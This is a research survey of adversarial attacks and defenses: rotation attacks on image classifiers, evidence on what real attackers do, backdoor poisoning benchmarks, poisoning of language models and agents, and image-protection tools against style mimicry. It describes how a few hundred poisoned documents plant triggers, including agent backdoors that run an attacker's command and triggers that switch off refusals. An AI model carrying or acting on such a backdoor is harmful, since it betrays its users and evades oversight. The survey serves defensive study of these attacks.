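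Rotating and shifting pictures fooled the classifiers even when no part of the picture left the frame. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by adding a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view and retraining the models on bordered pictures. A grid search over rotations and shifts still reduced the ordinary models' accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and 15.38% on ImageNet.

### Training against rotations

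The obvious remedy is to rotate and shift the training pictures at random. This raised accuracy under grid search to 95.79% on MNIST and 58.90% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy under grid search only from 31.42% to 32.90% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by ten percentage points.

Engstrom and colleagues got better results by applying worst-of-10 during training, drawing ten random transformations of each picture and training only on the one with the highest loss. This took about six times as long as ordinary training. Accuracy under grid search rose to 97.32% on MNIST, 69.17% on CIFAR-10 and 52.76% on ImageNet, while accuracy on unaltered pictures barely fell. They then had the model classify several randomly transformed copies of each input and take a majority vote. With both worst-of-10 training and voting, the best models reached 98%, 82% and 56%.

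So a developer who knows about rotations can defend against them much better, using the same search that an attacker would use, which takes little compute. The improvement on ImageNet was also large, but the attacker could still find a rotation or shift that fooled the model on many pictures it had classified correctly, even though the model had trained on the same kinds of changes. When Engstrom and colleagues combined rotations and shifts with small pixel changes, the total loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the separate losses.

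### The rules of the game

Rotations were one of several examples that led Gilmer and colleagues to question the small-perturbation rule itself. They found that well over fifty defense papers played roughly the same game. The attacker receives a random picture, may change it by at most ε, and wins if the classifier gets it wrong. They asked who would ever have to attack a system under those terms, and sorted attackers by what they are free to do:

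| The attacker may | Example |
|---|---|
| Alter a given input so that nobody could tell | None they found compelling |
| Alter a given input in any way that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Submit anything that looks real to a person | Walking past a face-recognition camera and a guard in disguise |
| Submit anything that carries a certain payload | Spam and malware |
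| Submit anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

In the pay-per-view case, the pirate needs to get the match past the filter but does not need to hide the changes. Viewers want to see the match, so they will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of someone's television, all of which pirates were already using. A filter that withstands every invisible change could still miss copies altered in these visible ways.

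Gilmer and colleagues examined the usual justifications for the rule in the same way. Defense papers often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. That attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also fall over in storms, so the cars' designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

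They also tried two crude attacks on an MNIST defense that nobody had broken under the small-perturbation rule. One changed only the background, leaving the digit readable, and reduced the defense's accuracy to 0%. The other drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It needed no access to the model, and it took a median of 6 tries before the model made a mistake.

An even simpler attacker submits unmodified pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defenses make this easier because they raise the error rate on such pictures. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiments, training against pixel changes raised the CIFAR-10 error rate from 7.38% to 19.79%.

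### Small perturbations as a test case

The main reply is that the ℓp ball was always meant as a simplified problem. Ian Goodfellow, one of the critique's five authors, had helped introduce it as a "toy problem" a few years earlier. Its great advantage is that the tester knows the right answer without asking anyone, since a picture extremely close to a 6 is still a 6. Nobody has a formula for which larger changes preserve a picture's content. For example, a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9. If researchers can't protect a classifier against changes they can define exactly, they may have little hope with changes they can't define. Goodfellow and the problem's other inventors hoped a solution would carry over to harder problems.

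That hope has not worked out well. Gilmer and colleagues noted that the best solutions essentially train on the measure itself and do not seem to generalize to other threat models. The MNIST results for shifted digits are a clear example. Testing was also much harder than expected, as the long series of broken defenses shows. Goodfellow still defended work on small perturbations as basic research that might matter for security later. That is a fair defense of the research, but it doesn't justify a developer presenting such a result as evidence that a product is secure.

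Goodfellow disagreed with the other authors about the attacker who submits unaltered pictures. In Goodfellow's view, security depends less on how many errors a model has than on how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A defense that makes more ordinary mistakes can then be worth having if attacks are common enough. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put this trade-off into a formula. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. If every mistake costs the same, the robust model breaks even when

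p × A = z

If an ordinary model has 95% accuracy and attacks make up 1% of its inputs, a defense is worth a loss of at most 0.95 points of accuracy. The pixel-trained CIFAR-10 model lost 12.41 points, so attacks would have to make up more than 13% of its inputs to justify the loss. This threshold depends heavily on the assumption that a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If it does 100 times as much, the threshold falls to about 0.15%. The formula also leaves out the cost of training, and it assumes that the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on ordinary inputs, whereas a pixel-trained model makes far more on rotated pictures.

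### What attackers have been seen to do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of how people attack machine-learning systems outside the laboratory. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got 2 results for "evasion" and 6 for "adversarial machine learning". In a later talk, Apruzzese (2023) said they had found no real incident in the database that stemmed from adversarial examples.

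They then turned to a security company that used image classifiers to detect phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most targeted sites. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages by hand until they had 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the classifier. The most common tricks were:

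- changing the style of the company's name (25 pages)
- blurring the logo (23)
- cropping (20)
- leaving out the company's name (16)
- leaving out the logo (13)

Some pages used more than one trick. None of the tricks requires knowledge of the detector's internals, and phishers have used some of them for decades to defeat software that reads text in images.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that they could not be certain how anyone had made these pages without asking the attackers. They also chose only pages the detector was unsure about, so the sample excluded any attack that made the detector confidently wrong. The sample shows that simple tricks are common and partly work, but it is weaker evidence that nobody uses anything better.

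Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) found similar behavior in about four million images they collected from social media for *Stealthy Porn*. To get past automatic filters, advertisers had altered more than 4,000 pornographic advertisements with visible noise, odd shapes, transparent boxes and changes of color. A person could see the tampering at once and still read the advertisement.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested seven phishing detectors on much more data, about 451,000 real phishing sites from 2021 to 2023. The detectors did 20.7% worse than on the curated collections their designers had used. Some of the drop occurred because companies redesign their logos and websites, which makes the detectors' reference lists out of date. But when Ji and colleagues examined 6,000 failures by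 hand, they found that removing a logo or changing its color was often enough to evade detection. One page had only put a company's name in capitals and a different font.

In May 2026, the network security paper *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still relied on the 2022 work for its claim that there was no concrete evidence of an intruder ever using gradients.

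 The same paper points out that outsiders normally have neither the gradients of such a system nor any way to query it.

Attackers who don't use gradients aren't always naive. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers one who runs the same kind of search as GCG but picks candidate changes at random. Some attacks rely on expertise instead of computation. In a 2021 contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analyzed, contestants had to modify ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded with all ten. The winners sent only 320 queries, but two people had worked for up to 42 days and used deep knowledge of how web pages are built. The fourth-placed team sent 9,982 queries, apparently from an automated process that took little human effort. Judged by queries alone, the winners' attack would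 seem to have taken the least effort.

Real systems also use other defenses alongside the classifier. At Facebook, a spammer had to get past checks for automated behavior, fake accounts and unusual activity before a classifier judged the content, and a blocked spammer usually could not tell which check had caught them. These defenses make it harder to find a successful attack by repeated tries, as worst-of-k does. They do less to stop someone who blurs an image once and posts it from a normal account.

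Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks and concluded that measures outside the model could have dealt with most of them. They thought a robust model was most justified when attackers had already stolen data from the company or could take the product apart at home, as with antivirus software. However, they left out attacks carried out by human effort alone, so we can learn little about naive attacks from their review.

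### Changes nobody trained for

If real attackers crop, blur and cover images, a test limited to small pixel changes measures the wrong thing, and a test limited to rotations is only a little better. Gilmer and colleagues proposed collecting many families of content-preserving changes and keeping one or more of them out of training, to simulate an attack the developer had not thought of. They thought this was more reliable than trying to measure the worst case among small pixel changes, though they did not expect it to stop an intelligent attacker.

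*Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (2023) brings the test closer to what content filters face. It alters ImageNet pictures using methods modeled on those people use to get banned images onto online platforms, such as laying another image or a pattern over the original. The attacker can make the changes as obvious as they like, provided a person can still make out the original picture.

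Many developers expected larger models and more varied training data to make models robust to simple changes. Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested this in *Lost in Translation*. They cropped a 224-pixel square from a 256-pixel picture, then moved the crop by one pixel, as if someone had turned the camera very slightly. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures in which the main object stayed in view throughout. Two of the models they tested, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, were trained on enormous image collections.

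For 6.55% of the pictures, at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts changed DINOv2's label. The figure was 14.63% for OpenCLIP and 13.55% for ResNet-50, a much older design, so scale had helped DINOv2 but not OpenCLIP. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures rose to 15.84% for DINOv2 and 34.75% for OpenCLIP. These figures include every change of label, even when the original label was wrong.

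The effect on the models' internal representations was larger. A representation is the list of numbers a network computes for a picture, and developers often reuse it for other tasks. Shifman and Weiss used it to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. A one-pixel shift could change which picture was chosen for 37.58% of pictures with DINOv2 and 42.99% with OpenCLIP. Training on billions of images had not by itself removed a weakness that researchers had known about for years. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for the vision models of 2026.

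A network designed to ignore shifts did better, but its guarantee covered only cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. When new scenery entered the frame instead, as it does when a real camera moves, the closest match changed for about a tenth of the pictures.

Shifman and Weiss proposed a fix that needs no retraining. A fixed formula scores every smaller square within the picture, and the classifier sees only the square with the highest score. A slightly shifted picture contains almost all the same squares, so the classifier usually receives exactly the same input as before. For a picture n pixels wide, squares k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the attacker's chance of success is at most

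1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

provided that the highest score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the picture. With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is about 9%. In practice the fix cut the share of changed matches for DINOv2 from 37.58% to about 5%, and cost less than two points of accuracy. The guarantee covers only shifts by whole pixels, and it weakens quickly as they grow. At nine pixels, the bound allows the attacker to succeed on up to 58% of pictures.

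## Backdoor defenses and the poisoning attacks chosen to test them (2017 to 2026)

The attackers described so far change the pictures that a finished classifier receives. A poisoning attacker changes the training data instead. Artists do the same when they alter their pictures to spoil them for AI training. Most research on poisoning concerns backdoors. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a small mark, called a trigger, to some of the training pictures. The trained model then assigns any picture with the trigger to a class the attacker chose but classifies all other pictures normally, so ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor.

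Researchers have tested backdoor defenses mainly against old, visible triggers and neglected hidden ones, which is the reverse of the imbalance in work on image attacks. With a few exceptions, these defenses stop simple triggers and miss elaborate ones, as we would expect if defenses fail against the attacks their testers left out.

### How poisoned pictures plant a backdoor

Suppose a training set has N pictures, each with a label y. The attacker takes M of them and applies a function φ that adds the trigger t to a picture x:

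x̂ = φ(x, t)

The poisoning rate is the share of the data that the attacker has altered:

r = M / N

In "dirty-label" poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to pictures and changes their labels to the target class. For example, the attacker adds a white square to one corner of truck pictures and labels them "bird", and the model learns to associate the square with "bird". In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so anyone who checks the labels finds them correct. This is harder because the model can also predict the label from the real birds in the pictures, which makes it less likely to learn the trigger.

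For backdoors, the ASR is the share of triggered test pictures that the model puts into the target class. Testers also need the clean accuracy, the share of unaltered pictures that the model gets right, because a defense can lower the ASR simply by ruining the model. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a large public test suite, combine the two into a defense effectiveness rate:

DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] / 2

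A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to zero but also cuts clean accuracy from 70% to 10% scores 0.7, so the separate figures are worth checking too.

These are some of the standard attacks:

| Attack | Change to the picture | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small visible patch | Wrong |
| Blended | A transparent overlay across the whole picture | Wrong |
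| SIG | A faint signal across the whole picture | Correct |
| Dynamic | A different generated pattern for each picture | Wrong |
| WaNet | A slight warping | Wrong |
| AdvDoor | One computed perturbation for all pictures | Wrong |
| Narcissus | A hidden pattern | Correct |

BadNets and Blended, both from 2017, come closest to naive attacks. The attacker adds a patch or an overlay to some pictures and relabels them, and doesn't need to compute anything or know which model the victim will train.

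Triggers cannot be ranked neatly from obvious to hidden. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK* that WaNet's warping is hard to see in a picture but not hidden in the model's internal features, while a later variant of Blended is easy to see but hidden in those features.

### The signals that defenses rely on

Nearly 60% of the defenses that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on a model after training, and another 33% change the training itself. Fewer than 5% clean the data beforehand. Each approach depends on some side effect of the backdoor:

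- Before training, Meta-Sift tries to pick out a subset of the data that is free of poison.
- During training, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) uses the fact that models usually learn poisoned pictures faster than clean ones, because a trigger is simpler than a real object. It sets aside pictures whose loss is unusually low early on, then makes the model unlearn them.
- After training, fine-pruning removes neurons with low activity and retrains the rest on clean pictures. Neural Cleanse looks for shortcuts in the model that lead directly from a small pattern to one class.
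- Once the model is in use, Scale-Up screens each incoming picture by checking how consistent the model's predictions are when the picture's values are scaled.

*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another defense applied during training, which attaches a shallow second branch to the network to absorb the backdoor. The branch tends to learn the trigger first, and extra terms in the training loss keep the main network from learning it too. The developer discards the branch after training.

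### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two small image datasets, and only about 20% on ImageNet. BadNets and Blended were the most common attacks, and the five most common all date from 2021 or earlier. Most attacks used wrong labels and visible triggers. Only 9 papers measured how well the attack was hidden, and about 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defense.

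Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, testing 16 defenses on MNIST, CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes) and ImageNet. They used four network designs and five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. They left every defense at its default settings, which they acknowledge probably made some look worse than they are.

On MNIST, the choice of attack among BadNets, Blended and WaNet made little difference. Two defenses, NAD (which retrains the model on clean images) and PDB (which plants its own protective backdoor), held the attack success rate of all three to roughly 10% to 18%, with clean accuracy above 90%. On CIFAR-100, both defenses could cut the attack success rate of simpler triggers to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy at 60% to 70%.

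Narcissus was much harder to stop. Meta-Sift and a defense called AIBD kept its ASR low on CIFAR-100, but only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace, which draws the backdoor into the last part of the network and then replaces that part, offered the best compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%. In a separate test, defenses that only detect backdoors caught successful BadNets attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks.

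Results on small images were also poor predictors of results on large ones. On ImageNet, NAD's clean accuracy fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes. Only Meta-Sift worked there, keeping clean accuracy at about 71% and the ASR of BadNets, Blended and WaNet at or below 0.7%, although it had ruined the models on CIFAR-100.

Adding an attack with a hidden trigger doesn't always make a test harder. Narcissus had an attack success rate (ASR) below 1% on MNIST and below 2% on ImageNet against undefended models, so a defense that did nothing would have looked excellent against it. Testers therefore need to report each attack's ASR on an undefended model, which Abad and colleagues found many papers omit.

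### Simple triggers that get through

Abad and colleagues warn that a defense that works in the worst case may still fail in an easier one. Their example is incompatibility clustering, a method for cleaning data before training, which left BadNets with an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.8% on CIFAR-100. But this defense did badly in general, with an average ASR of 95.1% across the attacks at a poisoning rate of 20%. Comparing triggers is also difficult because, without a defense, BadNets succeeded 97% to 99% of the time and WaNet only 34% to 48%. A lower ASR for WaNet under a defense could just mean that the attack was weaker to begin with.

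Wu and colleagues offer better evidence that age and simplicity don't make a trigger easy to stop. They ran 12 attacks against 16 defenses on four image datasets, and the whole suite covers 11,492 combinations of attack, defense and setting. Most defenses easily removed BadNets, but most had difficulty with Blended, which is just as old, on all four datasets. A developer who uses BadNets as the only simple trigger in testing would miss this.

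The closest match to the pattern seen elsewhere comes from Zhu and colleagues, who compared their own defense with ten others on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%. ESTI, one of the ten, reduced the attack success rate of BadNets to zero and that of Dynamic, whose trigger changes with every picture, to 0.23%, but left Blended, a fixed overlay from 2017, at 64.54%. Dynamic is more elaborate than Blended but not clearly better hidden, because Wu and colleagues found its patterns often highly visible. The result also comes from the designers of a competing defense, who had no particular reason to get the best results from ESTI.

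Zhu and colleagues also tested incomplete versions of their own defense. With one of its four extra loss terms removed, the defense reduced the ASR of SIG, a faint correct-label trigger, to zero, but BadNets still reached 99.69%. They attribute this to a few poisoned pictures leaking into the main network. However, this version also failed against WaNet and Dynamic, and the average ASR they report for it, 30.07%, is correct only if the BadNets figure was zero. The complete defense stopped all five triggers in that comparison.

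A defense like ABL, which detects poisoned pictures by how quickly the model learns them, could miss BadNets. Wu and colleagues found that models learn most triggers quickly but can learn the BadNets patch more slowly than the clean pictures. They suspect that the routine cropping and shifting of pictures during training disturbs such a small patch. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, though, ABL reduced BadNets to 3.04% and did worse against Blended, at 16.23%.

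These studies provide only thin evidence that some defenses stop hidden triggers but miss simple patches. They provide no evidence about plain label flipping, where the attacker changes labels without adding a trigger, because neither Wu and colleagues nor Abad and colleagues tested it.

### When less poison works better

An attacker can also save effort by poisoning less of the data. This usually weakens the backdoor, but it also weakens the signal the defense relies on. Wu and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% and found that some defenses did worse at the lower rates.

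ABL had the most dramatic failure, against a correct-label attack on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 pictures it set aside as suspicious were poisoned, but at 5% none were. The difference in loss between poisoned and clean pictures had become too small, so ABL unlearned 500 clean pictures and left the backdoor in place.

Defenses that retrain the model on clean pictures showed a related effect. As the poisoning rate rose, the attack success rate remaining after the defense first increased and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues think this happens because a lightly poisoned model already fits clean data very well. At 5% poisoning, one model correctly classified 99% of the retraining pictures before the defense began, so retraining changed little. At 10%, it classified 92% correctly, and the larger corrections also disrupted the backdoor.

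Abad and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 look similar for some defenses. The table shows the average ASR, in percent, at each poisoning rate:

| Defense | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD | 32.0 | 33.2 | 20.5 | 25.0 |
| PDB | 34.3 | 36.7 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| Trap and Replace | 26.7 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.5 |
| Meta-Sift | 8.3 | 22.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4 | 63.5 | 79.6 | 95.3 |

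NAD, PDB, and Trap and Replace all had their lowest average ASR at one of the two higher rates. But the averages at different rates do not cover the same attacks. Narcissus alters only pictures from the target class, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100, so it can't reach a rate of 5%. The averages at the lower rates probably include this difficult attack, and its absence at the higher rates could explain much of the drop. Meta-Sift did worse as the amount of poison grew, as one would expect, and so did Spectral Signatures, which filters out pictures with unusual internal features.

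Results at low poisoning rates are also unstable. When Abad and colleagues ran a BadNets test ten times at a 0.5% poisoning rate, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defenses. One good run at a low rate is therefore weak evidence that a defense works.

### A few hundred crude documents

Developers train language models on text from the public web, where anyone can post a page. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could get into the data. The assumption implied that larger models are safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would need to poison more of it.

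Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

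The poison was crude. Each document contained some ordinary text, a fixed trigger phrase and a stretch of random gibberish, and the aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw the phrase. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text consists of unlikely words:

perplexity = exp(−the average of log p(token) over the text)

The researchers compared the model's continuations of 300 test passages with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

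With 100 poisoned documents, the attack did not work reliably on any model, but with 250 it worked on all four sizes and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no apparent protection.

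The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training data in two further experiments. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For the Llama model, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate.

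None of these models had a backdoor defense, so the experiments didn't test whether one would work. They undermine the idea that a large training set is itself a defense. They also show why researchers may learn little about language models from tests at poisoning rates of 1% or 5%, since attackers could succeed at rates thousands of times lower.

The study has important limits. Producing gibberish is simple and does little harm, and Anthropic said in its account of the work that it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models or more harmful behavior. Souly and colleagues did not give the poisoned base models the later training that turns them into assistants. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Anthropic also argued that an attacker's main obstacle has always been getting any document into the training data, rather than the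 number of documents, because an attacker who can get one web page included can make that page longer.

### What followed in 2026

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of those limits. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command of the attacker's choice.

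The backdoor survived the clean training. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for a 1.7-billion-parameter agent and 13.1% for a 600-million-parameter one. A rare string of symbols, the more traditional kind of trigger, reached only 10.5% on the largest agent. Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose were usually more effective than imitations of chat transcripts, and they have no distinctive format for a data filter to detect. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests of ability.

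The main experiments used about 100 million tokens of poison, far more than the 420,000 in the gibberish attack. The largest model still ran the command on some prompts when Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 0.0005% of the training text, or about 500,000 tokens. All their models saw the same amount of text, so the study does not separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the text.

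*SilentCall* (2026) separates the effect of the number of poisoned examples from the effect of their share of the data, for fine-tuning. In 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Backdoors became common once there were about 1,000. This supports the claim that the number matters more than the share, but the number needed was well above 250, so it evidently depends on the behavior and the training method.

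Model size also has mixed effects. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), where the attacker trained only a small add-on to the model, a model with 7 billion parameters needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no steady trend between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Backdoors that cause wrong classifications worked on most models but only 2% to 15% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. That same model was among the most vulnerable to backdoors that switch off refusals. A developer who tests only one behavior could easily conclude, wrongly, that a model resists poisoning.

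Triggers for language models can also be rules, such as a writing style, which let the attacker produce unlimited new examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that such a rule cannot stay secret if it enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. Because the training that plants the rule is also a way to learn it, a defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and recover the rule. Choosing a rule that is too hard to learn would not help the attacker, because the model would not learn it either.

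The proof does not cover attackers who edit the model's weights directly, and it assumes that the defender already has representative examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. Kaneko suggests these could come from deliberate testing or from investigating an incident. A developer who never thought to look for a particular kind of trigger, however simple, would not have such examples.

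## Tools that alter images to stop AI training on them (2020 to 2026)

People who post pictures online usually can't stop others from training a model on them, but they can poison the pictures before posting them by adding small changes that spoil what the model learns. Here the defender is the image owner who adds the poison, and the attacker is anyone who trains on the images without permission. Unlike a backdoor, this poison has no trigger and is meant to make the model bad at one task, such as recognizing the owner's face or copying the owner's style.

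Fawkes, released in July 2020, altered photos of faces to stop AI training on them. In 2023, researchers offered similar tools to artists worried about style mimicry, in which someone trains an image generator on a few dozen of an artist's works to make new pictures in the same style. The developers tested these tools against several countermeasures and reported that the protection largely held. In later tests, simple image processing removed much of the protection, and one tool was weaker than claimed even against copiers who made no attempt to get around it.

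### What the tools disturb

These image generators are latent diffusion models. An encoder compresses a picture into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder turns such a list back into a picture. A denoiser between them learns to remove random noise from the compressed version. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. People usually copy an artist's style by fine-tuning such a model, which means training it a little further on the artist's pictures.

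Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023), in *Glaze*, described a tool that targets the encoder. It first makes a copy of the picture x in a different style T, such as Van Gogh's. Call this copy Ω(x, T), and the encoder E. Glaze then searches for a small change δ that minimizes

‖E(x + δ) − E(Ω(x, T))‖

while keeping the visible difference below a limit. The altered picture looks almost the same to a person, but its compressed version is close to that of the Van Gogh copy. A model fine-tuned on many such pictures learns to associate the wrong style with the artist's name.

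*Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) also pushed the encoder's output toward that of an unrelated image, while raising the denoiser's error. *Anti-DreamBooth* (Van Le, Phung and colleagues, 2023) targeted only the denoiser. It was meant to stop people from fine-tuning a model on someone's pictures to make fake photographs of that person. Because fine-tuning changes the denoiser, the method alternates between simulating some fine-tuning and using PGD, the gradient search from the work on image classifiers, to raise the resulting model's error.

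### What the developers tested

Shan and colleagues had artists judge whether Glaze still worked after a copier added noise to the protected pictures or compressed them. They also tested denoising and upscaling (enlarging a picture and filling in detail), and retraining the encoder on pictures that Glaze had altered. The artists rated the protection successful more than 85% of the time in every case. However, they counted any poor imitation as a success, and noise and compression often caused poor imitations by themselves. Shan and colleagues describe applying the denoising and upscaling to the finished imitations, so the model had still trained on damaged pictures.

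Liang and Wu claimed that Mist withstands cropping and resizing, but their figures are mixed. Their precision measure is high when generated pictures resemble the originals. In one fine-tuning test, it was 0.88 for unprotected paintings and 0.10 for paintings protected with Mist's default settings. Cropping and resizing the protected paintings raised it to 0.72. A second measure of similarity recovered only partly. An earlier paper from the same project, *Adversarial Example Does Good* (2023), had found that standard cleaning methods partly undid its protection, and that a form of upscaling worked best.

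In the Anti-DreamBooth tests, a face detector found no face in 7% of the pictures generated from unprotected photographs and in 63% of those generated from protected ones. Saving the protected photographs as JPEG files before training lowered the second figure to between 8% and 19%, depending on the amount of compression. This naive attack largely restored recognizable faces, but Van Le and colleagues concluded that their defense had "reasonable robustness" because they relied on a general measure of image quality, which still showed damage.

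### Ten artists, three tools

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested all three tools in the same way. They took 18 pictures by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and protected them with each tool. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open image generator, on the protected pictures, either as they were or after one of four removal methods:

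- Gaussian noising adds faint random noise.
- DiffPure adds noise and has another image generator take it out again.
- Noisy upscaling adds noise and then runs an upscaler trained on noisy pictures.
- IMPRESS++ uses the encoder to compute a change that counteracts the protection, and also cleans up the generated pictures. Of the four, only this one needs access to the model's internals.

Crowd workers then compared pairs of pictures generated from the same prompt, one by a model trained on protected art and the other by a model trained on the unprotected originals. They chose the picture of higher quality and, separately, the one closer to the artist's style. With ten prompts and five workers per comparison, there were 50 votes per artist on each question. The success rate is the share of votes for the picture from the model trained on protected art.

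The success rate should be about 50% if a removal method works perfectly, because the two models are then equally good and workers should choose each about half the time. If the protection works perfectly, workers should always prefer the other picture, and the rate should be near zero. A rate of 40% therefore means the protection has nearly failed, although it may sound as if most imitations were unsuccessful.

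Careless voting would also push the rate toward 50%, and answers in a pilot study were barely better than random. Hönig and colleagues therefore added a training session and accepted only workers who got at least 80% of the control questions right. The low success rates when no removal method was used suggest that these workers could see the damage. The table shows average success rates in percent, with quality first and style second.

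| Removal method | Anti-DreamBooth | Glaze | Mist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 / 21.8 | 22.2 / 30.8 | 9.0 / 19.4 |
| Gaussian noising | 20.6 / 31.2 | 29.6 / 35.4 | 21.0 / 35.4 |
| DiffPure | 26.6 / 31.0 | 32.0 / 37.6 | 35.8 / 37.4 |
| IMPRESS++ | 32.2 / 28.6 | 35.4 / 27.8 | 37.4 / 31.6 |
| Noisy upscaling | 45.0 / 44.0 | 39.4 / 41.6 | 42.8 / 44.2 |
| Best of the four | 56.6 / 52.4 | 56.6 / 51.2 | 62.0 / 53.4 |

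Noisy upscaling was the best single method against every tool, beating even IMPRESS++, the most elaborate. Its median success rate against Glaze was 40% across the ten artists. Adding noise alone, a very naive attack, helped much less. Shan and colleagues had come close to noisy upscaling when they combined compression with upscaling. Hönig and colleagues found that upscaling magnifies the flaws that compression leaves, but that an upscaler trained on noisy pictures removes added noise and the protection with it.

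The last row exceeds 50% because the copier gets four tries at each picture and the comparison model gets one, so it doesn't mean that protected art is easier to copy. But a real copier can also try several methods and keep the best result.

Results varied a lot between artists. The quality rate for noisy upscaling against Glaze ranged from 12% for one contemporary artist to 56% for Alphonse Mucha and Edward Hopper. The artist with the lowest rate was also hard to imitate from unprotected work. None of the tools let artists check how well it protected their own style.

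### Copiers who made no attempt at evasion

In the most naive case, shown in the first row of the table, the copier downloads the protected pictures and fine-tunes a model on them with an ordinary public script, perhaps without knowing they were altered. Against Glaze, this alone reached 22.2% for quality and 30.8% for style.

The original Glaze results imply a much lower figure. Shan and colleagues reported that about 4% of imitations failed when the art was unprotected and about 6% succeeded when it was protected. Someone comparing one imitation of each kind would prefer the one from protected art only if it succeeded or the other failed, which can happen in at most 10% of cases.

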